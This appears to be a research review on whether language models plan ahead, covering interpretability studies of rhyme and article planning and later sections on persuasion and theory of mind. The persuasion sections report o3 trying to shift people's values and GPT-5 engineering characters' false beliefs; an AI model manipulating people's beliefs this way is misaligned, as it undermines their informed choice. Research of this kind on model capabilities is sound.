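Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that differ in how much they demand of the future. They worried, as Garg does, that a probe can learn part of the task itself. Instead of training probes to predict chosen properties, they trained a network to compress all of a model's hidden states over the opening of a text into a single code from a fixed list, and another to do the same for its last hidden state at each later token. They then counted how often the codes occurred together. The mutual information

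$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

is zero if the opening's code $Z_A$ gives no information about the later code $Z_B$, and increases the more it gives. They divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show how the connection changes with distance but not how strong it is overall.

In one task, small GPT-style models continued sentences of 16 to 67 tokens generated by an artificial grammar. The opening of a sentence was most informative about the next token, and about a fifth as informative about the token ten places after that. A larger model showed the same rapid decline.

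In the other task, the prompt listed the links of a network of numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. If the links include 11–8, 1–11 and 8–2, a correct answer is "1 11 8 2". The connection did not fade in this task, and on the short paths the opening was more informative about the second intermediate point (8) than about the first (11). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that this resembles working backwards from the goal, as a person might. This pattern makes sense for a model that has to write the path forwards, because 11 is the right first step only if it leads to 8 and then to 2. Penalizing errors on the first step is therefore enough to reward looking further ahead, even though the model is trained on one token at a time.

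They trained a second set of models to predict several coming tokens at once, using extra output layers that they later removed. This lengthened preparation only slightly. On grammar sentences, the connection declined a little more slowly over the first ten tokens. On long paths, it was somewhat more even across the steps, and the share of correct paths rose from 60% to 85%. On short paths, the new models were no better (88% against 92%, within the variation between runs). *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains models to run their hidden states several steps ahead before they output a word. This improved results on Sudoku and similar puzzles, which suggests that models don't learn some useful look-ahead from ordinary training.

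The path task also tested whether the model represented correct routes it didn't take. Every network of points contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no points in common. When the model wrote one correct path, its hidden states over the prompt were 7.6 times as informative about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and about 1.5 times as informative on long ones. So the model had done more than find a single answer. It may have kept the second path as an alternative, or just marked every point between start and goal before selecting a path.

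Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning, and that their method describes averages over many texts rather than any single text. The contrast between the tasks is also hard to interpret, for a reason similar to the problem of the ceiling for probes. In the path task, the links determine which paths are correct, so the prompt contains nearly all the information about the later steps. In the grammar task, the opening of a sentence allows many continuations, and if the model samples its words, each choice makes the rest less predictable from the opening. Even a model that prepared as much as possible would therefore show a decline on the grammar task but not on the path task. In the reply to the child, "mammals" is more like a point on a path than a word in a grammar sentence only if something in her message requires it, and the obvious candidate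 is her mistake about fish.

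## Whether stored plans cause the words that follow

In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line limits which words can end the second, and the rest of the second line has to make sense with its last word. A model might write a plausible second line and select a rhyme only at the last word, though by then no rhyming word may fit. Or it might select a rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it. Because both methods can produce a good couplet, researchers have tested which one a model uses by changing its hidden states while it was writing, then checking whether the last word changed and whether the words before it changed to fit.

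### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model took the most probable token at each step and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

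To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a second network that imitates part of the model's computation with 30 million features. They worked back from the output "rabbit" through the features that had contributed to it and reached the line break, a token that the model processes before it writes any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted that word at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

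The researchers traced this path in the imitation, and Claude itself might work differently, so they tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same edit had no effect at any other token.

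The words before the rhyme changed too. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features at the line break had activated features that typically come before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. This is better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme. If the "rabbit" features merely promoted words associated with rabbits, one would expect words such as "ears" and "burrows", but "like" has no special connection with rabbits and is useful here only because it leads to the word "rabbit".

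To see how often this works, they added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the target word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, the model mentioned a meadow when the target was "green" and "a lone white rabbit" when it was "rabbit". It prepared for the target much less in some lines, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a verse about a bot named Claude. In one case, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent partly the animal and not just the word.

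The 70% result shows that Claude can write towards a word that researchers have inserted, but not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues report only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or the features may not have captured the plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes.

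### "An" before "accountant"

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's parameters are not public. Hanna and Ameisen used a similar method on the open Qwen-3 models, which let them compare models of different sizes. They looked for both forward and backward planning, starting with a much shorter plan, in which the model chooses "an" because "accountant" comes next.

Claude 4 Sonnet generated descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and the researchers discarded or rewrote the unsuitable ones. The final set had 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an". Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion did gradually better on "an". The smallest model to get more than 80% of the "an" cases right had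 14 billion parameters.

The smaller models failed even though they had the vocabulary. Given the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters named the expected profession or object more than 80% of the time. The same gap was clearer in a second task, where weak models continued sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are 1 dog". They could calculate the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. The 8-billion-parameter model already chose "is" whenever it should have on this task.

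To test whether features for "accountant" caused the choice of "an", Hanna and Ameisen removed them where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. On the "an" examples, removing the features made the correct article less likely and boosting them made it far more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had much effect on the "a" examples, which makes sense if "a" is the default and the planned word matters only when the model needs "an". Boosting random features did not help.

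The dog sentences make it less plausible that "an accountant" works like a single long word for the model, with no planning involved, since "is 1" is hardly a unit. The accountant feature promotes "an" largely through other features, because its effect shrank a great deal when the researchers froze them. When the researchers boosted the planning features while models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put an article before it.

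The middle-sized models apparently fail because they don't represent the coming word in time. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer planning features active than when they got it right. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models seldom had any.

The ability is also uneven across languages. In Spanish, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun, no Qwen-3 model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features to edit. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the features that represent the upcoming noun produced the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen infer that models learn to plan one kind of case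 at a time, starting with common ones.

Assistant training doesn't seem to be the main cause. The purely pretrained Qwen-3 models did slightly better than the assistants on "a" and "an". The assistants did much better on "is" and "are", perhaps because their later training included more mathematics.

### Rhymes that Qwen looks up late

An article comes immediately before its noun, while a rhyme may be eight or ten words away. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme in about 60% of them and matched at least the vowel in about 80%.

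Tracing the rhymes in larger models revealed little sign, at the start of the second line, of how it would end. Late in the line, features that mark its approaching end become active. Attention heads then draw the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, which makes a suitable word more likely. In "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", they bring in the sound of "stayed" about halfway through the second line.

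Editing the models' features supported this account. Boosting the features for a line's approaching end made most models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening these features cut rhyming accuracy on couplets that had previously rhymed to below 20% in all but the smallest model. So the model mostly retrieves the rhyme just before using it, much as other models retrieve a character's belief from the story when answering a question about it.

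The researchers then weakened the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and their wording before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain. To compare the two wordings, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and rewritten lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each. But it reached that rhyme about equally often from both, so the rewritten words weren't preparation for it.

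Some preparation occurred over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer ordinary stories, the model sometimes built a phrase around the target word, such as "a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the 14-billion model's outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it, and smaller models did worse.

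### What the line break contributes

Claude's candidate rhymes were active at the line break, whereas Qwen used information from the end of the first line. Ma and Rui tested both positions in 14 open models by activation patching. They used pairs of first lines whose last words had similar meanings but different sounds, so the patch changed the sound without much changing the topic. One pair was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line with "fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One patched couplet ended "and hoped that someone would appear".

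The table shows the share of completions that used the other line's rhyme after the researchers replaced the states in every layer at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the rhyme stored at the line break matters only in Gemma-3 27B. A probe can also read a rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but replacing it makes almost no difference to the words that follow.

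In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. Patching the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The line break's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and its 95% interval is 48% to 78%. A larger steering experiment showed the same shift to the line break, where steering succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40.

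They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five together redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter version, which changed only what those heads had picked up from the last word, redirected 57%, about 90% of the peak rate from replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because there were so few prompts.

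Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, covered more models with a simpler tool. They took 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and ten groups of rhyming words, and steered from one rhyme to another by adding

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}})$$

to the hidden state at a single token. Here $\bar{h}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{old}}$ are the average states, at that token and layer, over 85 first lines with the new rhyme and 85 with the old one. At the last word of the first line this worked in every model, and all but the weakest rhymers produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. At the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

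Ma and Rui leave the cause of this pattern open. Size alone can't explain it, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Assistant training can't either, because the pretrained versions of both Gemma models behave the same way.

Even Gemma-3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone to rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked the second line's tokens from drawing on the last word of the first line, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but rhyming broke down when they blocked both. The line break appears to hold a second copy of the rhyme that the model can do without.

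Researchers traced the rhyme in Gemma-2 9B from the end of the first line into the second. Two attention heads draw on the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only towards its end. For example, the model completed a couplet about a house of "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "rain", it preferred "enduring sun and rain". The choice between "every" and "sun" comes before the rhyming word, so the rhyme affected the wording that leads up to it.

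The size of this effect comes from the difference between the model's scores for "sun" and "every". It was −2.6 normally and 5.48 with steering. When the researchers left the model unsteered but gave the two heads the outputs they would have had under steering, the difference was 4.61. The heads therefore accounted for

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

of the change. In the four couplets they analysed, the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

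### Whether the line leads to its rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely by deleting the first line and the last word of the second. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model has no first line to rhyme with. If it still tends to supply "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering raised the likelihood of the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines did for theirs. The researchers conclude that models with at least one billion parameters plan implicitly.

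The subject of a couplet could produce some of this result without a plan. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", a second line about a bird in flight may well end in "sing" because birds sing. Steering reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the average state for lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" probably reflects those words' meanings as well as their sound. When the researchers steered the bird couplet towards this rhyme, they got "bathed in a golden light", and "golden" goes with "light" even when nothing has to rhyme. For some rhymes they balanced the final words in their training lines, which should help. Pairs like "fright" and "fear", which are close in meaning but don't rhyme, would be a better control, but Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme and not whether the rest of the line led to it.

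For Qwen-3, the result seems to conflict with the finding that rewritten lines did no better than the originals at reaching a new rhyme. But in that test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued steering while the model chose the last word, so any effect of the rewritten line was added to the effect of strong steering. The line could still have made a difference, because the models missed the new rhyme more than half the time, and a well-prepared line should have helped. However, the steering was heavy (−3 times the old features and 7 times the new ones) and may have disrupted the preparation that lighter steering would have produced. The most likely interpretation is that Qwen-3's lines make their rhymes slightly more likely, through subject matter or a little late preparation, but that the model doesn't compose the whole line around a chosen word.

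### Planning and improvising in one small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the assistant version of Gemma-2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that promotes "habit" and that, when suppressed earlier in the line, would change the next word and at least one word after it, and remove "habit" from the output. They found none. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. These features seem to have responded to the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", so the model improvised the rhyme.

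The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 simple Python tasks that it had solved, classifying 13 as planning and 11 as improvising and leaving the other 36 unclassified. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma and then an instruction to sort by element 1 (Python counts from 0). A feature for "1" was already active when the model predicted the comma, eight tokens before the "1" itself. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma is needed only because the sorting instruction follows, much as "an" is needed because "accountant" follows.

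Other cases are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, a formula needed the factor (n+2), and the study traces the plan for "2" to a feature in the lowest layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. If the task was worded in the usual order ("find the n-th tetrahedral number"), the model hadn't yet read which number it had to compute, so a state at "find" can't be a plan for this formula, whatever effect suppressing it has. The criterion may be too easy to meet, because almost any edit that sends a program down a different path will also remove some later token. The study did exclude both planned tokens already in the prompt and edits that produced nonsense.

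Nainani and colleagues also ran the tasks on the pretrained version of the model. It solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. The planning tasks may be harder, though. On the tetrahedral task, the pretrained model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led the model to the right answer. They conclude that assistant training improves how the model chooses between plans but doesn't create its ability to plan.

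### Why the verdicts differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models, and partly because they count different things as a plan.

| Study | Models | Evidence required for a plan | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word at the line break change the ending and the words before it | Plans, with the features found in about half of the poems |
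| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | The rewritten line also makes the new rhyme easier to reach | Larger models store the rhyme but prepare little for it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families | Replacing the state at one token redirects the rhyme | Line break used only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line alone points to it | All models plan |
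| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Suppressing a feature for the last word changes earlier words | Improvises on the one prompt tested |

The hidden state at the last word of the first line encodes how that word sounds. Changing that state from "wing" to "light" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with "light". Changing the rhyme this way shows where the model gets it from, but not that the model has chosen anything in advance. The claim that all 23 models plan their couplets therefore depends on second lines that still point to their rhyme when the first line is removed. Lindsey and colleagues didn't examine the first line's last word in Claude, so nobody knows whether Claude could also do without the line break, as Gemma-3 27B can.

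A model's use of information at the line break doesn't show that it plans either, because the line break may hold only a copy of the rhyme sound. Claude's line break also held representations of two specific words that appear nowhere in the prompt. A representation of "rabbit" can guide the model to write "like a" before it, but the sound "-abbit" can't, since "habit" fits that sound equally well. The rhyme features in Qwen-3 represent separate vowels and consonants, and the experiments on the larger Gemma models tracked groups of rhyming words. Only in Claude have researchers traced a whole line of verse to one chosen word, and they did so in a limited number of poems.

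The results on "a" and "an" differ for other reasons. Maar and colleagues collected questions that call for answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and steered the models at the question mark. This changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models in the accountant experiment always wrote "a". But every question about elephants called for "an", so the steering direction may also contain the article. Hanna and Ameisen could rule out a direct effect of this kind because they froze the other features. Steering can also bring out connections that a model rarely uses unaided, as boosting features did in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So a small model may have a usable link from noun to article, but a model may need to be larger to use that link reliably.

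All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current assistants are far more capable. Performance improved with size in the Qwen-3 experiments and in most of the measures that Maar and colleagues used, which suggests that newer models plan more, but the contrast between Gemma and Llama is a reason not to predict the mechanism from size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, argues that the representations a model can put into words form a shared workspace. If planned rhymes are part of that workspace, a researcher could also test a newer model by asking for its planned rhyme before it starts the line and checking the answer against the features active at the line break.

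### A planned word without a purpose

Planning a rhyme is different from planning toward a communicative goal. "Rabbit" completes the couplet for any reader, so Claude could have planned it without representing one. Similarly, "accountant" fits the description no matter who asks. In both cases the text determines the target, and the model succeeds by choosing a word that fits.

The features also don't encode why the word is there. The accountant feature in Qwen-3 responds to the word in any context, and Claude's "green" feature responds to "green" even when it is misspelt. Likewise, if a feature for "mammals" were active before an assistant replied to the child who thinks whales are fish, that wouldn't show that the model was going to correct her.

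The added words make the separation clearer. There was no reason to end a poem about boxes of books in "green", but once the feature for that word was added, Claude wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The part of the network that builds a line towards a word evidently works even when that word serves no purpose.

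## Whether models plan around their partner's mind

What to tell somebody depends on what that person already believes and wants. *Planning theory of mind* is the ability to choose words or actions by the effect they will have on another mind. A system with this ability uses its representation of its partner to form its plan. Tests that only cover what a character in a story believes don't require this ability, since nothing the model says can change the character's mind.

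### A game of selective disclosure

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests for this ability with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three policy proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, each proposal may raise or lower the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring C. The persuader may withhold facts but can't lie.

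The target chooses the proposal $p$ with the highest score

$$U(p) = \sum_k v_k\, e_{pk}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the target likes attribute $k$, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it doesn't care. In a simple version, $e_{pk}$ is 1 if the target believes that the proposal raises the attribute, −1 if it believes that the proposal lowers it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers built every game so that the target would choose A after learning two particular facts, but B after learning everything. The table shows how this works for a target that likes all three attributes. The starting scores are invented.

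| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C weakens safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

When two proposals tie, the target keeps the one it already preferred, so praising A is not enough. Telling the target everything also fails.

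The target is a program that sends scripted replies. GPT-4o classifies each message to it as stating a fact, asking what the target knows or asking what it wants. The target answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and ignores rhetoric. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, and could win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to ask for this information.

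A persuader who asks nothing and states $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The factor in front of the bracket is the chance of never mentioning either of the two facts that favour B. The bracket is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that the persuader avoids those two. The product peaks at 7.5%, when $n = 6$. The researchers used a slightly higher chance level of 10%.

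### How people and o1-preview played

In the hidden condition, 124 people won 29% of about 200 games. They won 22% in the revealed condition, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, won 78% in the revealed condition. In the hidden condition, its win rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not reliably better than 10%, though another figure in the paper implies that it won only 10% of these games. Some people never won and others won every game, so few individual players had a win rate near 29%.

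People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of their games, but no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview stated an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people stated 0.5. People had won none of their games after one message, 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did no better with eight messages than with one, so they apparently learned nothing useful about the target from talking to it.

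Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions for the hidden condition and ran 20 games with each version. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about preferences didn't help. Showing it a complete winning game raised its success from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose explicitly, on every turn, between asking and disclosing raised it to 80%, as high as in the revealed condition. That is only 16 wins, but it suggests that o1-preview could use the answers it got but had asked too few questions. Models without training in long reasoning also asked more under the new instructions, in some cases in every game, but didn't win more often.

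### The same strategy with a human target

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 against the bot and then against people. In one experiment, the human targets played a role with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing accordingly. In another, they had their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

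| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders is statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The samples are also small, and the 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers discarded 44% of the games with assigned preferences and 53% of those with real ones because the target's first choice didn't fit the preferences.

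Against the bot in the hidden condition, o3 asked 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 and stated 2.5. So o3 did ask questions, but it stated too many facts, and its 6% win rate is about what a player would get by stating five facts at random. With human targets who had assigned preferences, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still won half the time.

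Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen given the facts in each of these conversations. In the hidden condition with assigned preferences, o3 would have won 2% of its games against the bot instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%. Human targets must therefore have changed their minds for reasons that would not have changed the bot's choice. Yet they almost never chose worse than the bot. They made the same choice in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%.

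Ties may explain much of this. In the example above, learning that A speeds up development makes A and C equally good to the target. The bot stays with C, but a person who sees no difference might choose A to oblige the persuader, and A is in fact better for her. If a target in this example settles every tie in the persuader's favor, a persuader who states two random facts wins 35% of the time, and one who states four wins 45%. In the hidden condition with assigned preferences, human persuaders stated about two facts per game and won 34% of games, while o3 stated about four and won 51%. The real games may have had different scores, and nobody picks facts completely at random, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that 7.5% is much too low a chance level for human targets, and that o3 could have beaten people in the hidden condition mainly by stating more facts.

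The researchers offer other explanations too. People volunteer information, for instance by asking which option is best for the environment, and this makes the hidden condition more like the revealed one, where o3 does well. But if o3 had used that information to select the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot as well. o3 also seems to have tried to change what people valued. In one conversation it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which may well persuade a person but can't affect the bot, because its preferences are fixed.

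The two results are therefore compatible. A model can persuade the bot only with well-chosen facts, and revealing a single fact in favour of B can lose the game. People forgive irrelevant facts, resolve ties in the persuader's favour and may respond to rhetoric, so persuading them is weak evidence that a model has planned around their beliefs.

Moore and colleagues go further and suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations. They concede that limits on memory or multi-step planning, or a poor match with such an unhelpful target, could also explain its failures. The revealed condition counts somewhat against their interpretation. A persuader who ignored the target's preferences would have won few of those games, so o3 must have used the description of the target's mind to decide what to say. It had trouble obtaining such a description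 for itself. (Selective disclosure meets at most the first part of Grice's condition, since it works best when the target doesn't wonder what the persuader has left out.)

### Expert persuaders and tailoring

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion outside a game. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations, mostly about British policy, with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. After the debaters trained against the AI, it was still 4.1 points ahead.

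That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, about 50 words every 92 seconds. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

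Tailoring an argument to the listener seems to have made little difference. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is a weak test of tailoring because it groups appeals to values with storytelling and depends on self-reports. It also doesn't show whether an AI would benefit from tailoring, since the researchers instructed the models to rely on information. But earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models gave similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that personalization matters less than further training and prompting, which raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and 27% respectively.

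One explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues consider for the effect of volume is that the more claims someone hears, the more likely it is that one will suit them. This fits the MindGames results well. A persuader who doesn't know which argument will work can make all of them, as long as the rest do no harm. In MindGames, some arguments do harm, because the bot abandons A once it learns enough in favour of B.

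The debaters may have chosen claims to suit the listener. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase to about 4.6. They made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI but were just as persuasive. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive for the same number of claims, though this difference could be due to chance.

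When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI also gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers. But among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Planning when there is nothing to ask

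Models do better when they don't have to question anyone. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual false-belief story. A model was told what a character should end up believing, and had to produce that belief by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make the barista Noor believe that her pitcher still held oat milk, the model would have to get her out of the room before the milk was swapped.

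GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its results varied more than the humans' did with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. It was about as good at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far worse at producing them. This is good evidence that a model newer than o3 can choose a series of actions for their effect on beliefs. But the characters believe whatever they see, and the model controls what they see, so the task resembles the revealed condition of MindGames.

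In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the teacher can't ask the learner anything but can infer what she doesn't know from what she does. The learner moves down a diagram of linked circles and collects the points in each. She knows only some of the links and takes the best route she knows. The teacher can see every link and the route the learner took, and may reveal one link to her.

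In an example from the instructions, she passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The middle one also has a link to a circle worth 3. She would have gone there if she had known about the link, so she evidently doesn't know it, and revealing it would raise her total to 6. An ideal teacher makes this inference for every set of links $T$ that the learner might know, given her route $\zeta$, and scores each link $x$ by

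$$U(x) = \sum_T P(T \mid \zeta)\,\big[V_{T \cup \{x\}} - V_T\big]$$

where $V_T$ is the most points she can get if she knows the links in $T$. A simpler teacher might reveal whichever link connects the most valuable circles, even if the learner has just used it.

The researchers fitted this ideal teacher and several simpler ones to the choices of 12 language models. The ideal teacher best explained most models' choices, and most models scored close to it. Results were more mixed for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. People were more divided than the models, since some seemed to infer the learner's gaps while others followed the points.

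Harootonian and colleagues warn that a good fit to the ideal teacher doesn't prove that a model represents the learner's knowledge, because it might have learned a direct mapping from routes to good advice. This worry is more serious because, among the rules the ideal teacher was compared with, those that don't model the learner, such as following the points, also ignore the route she took. A rule that used the route, such as revealing the most valuable turning she passed by, would give the right answer in the example without representing what she knows. If that rule fitted the models' choices as well as the ideal teacher does, the study would provide no evidence that the models represent their partner.

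### Asking before answering

A good partner model should also register what it doesn't know about the partner, and sometimes the model should respond by asking. The benefit of asking can be calculated. Let $z$ be the unknown fact about the user, $a$ a possible reply and $s(a, z)$ how good that reply would be. If the user's answer would settle $z$, asking first improves the expected score by

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a s(a, z)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(a, z)\big]$$

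In the earlier example with simple and technical replies, the best guess scores 0.74 both before and after the remark that suggests a child. Asking first would score 0.81 before the remark and 0.87 after it. The remark gives the model more information about the user but makes its guess less certain, so the gain from asking rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

In practice, models ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it is ambiguous, but rarely ask the user what she meant when they have to answer it. For example, "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" might be a request for a literal translation or for the flower's usual name. Models ask even less often when they also have documents retrieved by a search, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

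*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests models in longer conversations with several types of simulated user, including some who are vague, some who contradict themselves and some who have their facts wrong. Most models scored above 70% overall, but they increasingly failed to ask for clarification as the conversation went on. Larger models did better.

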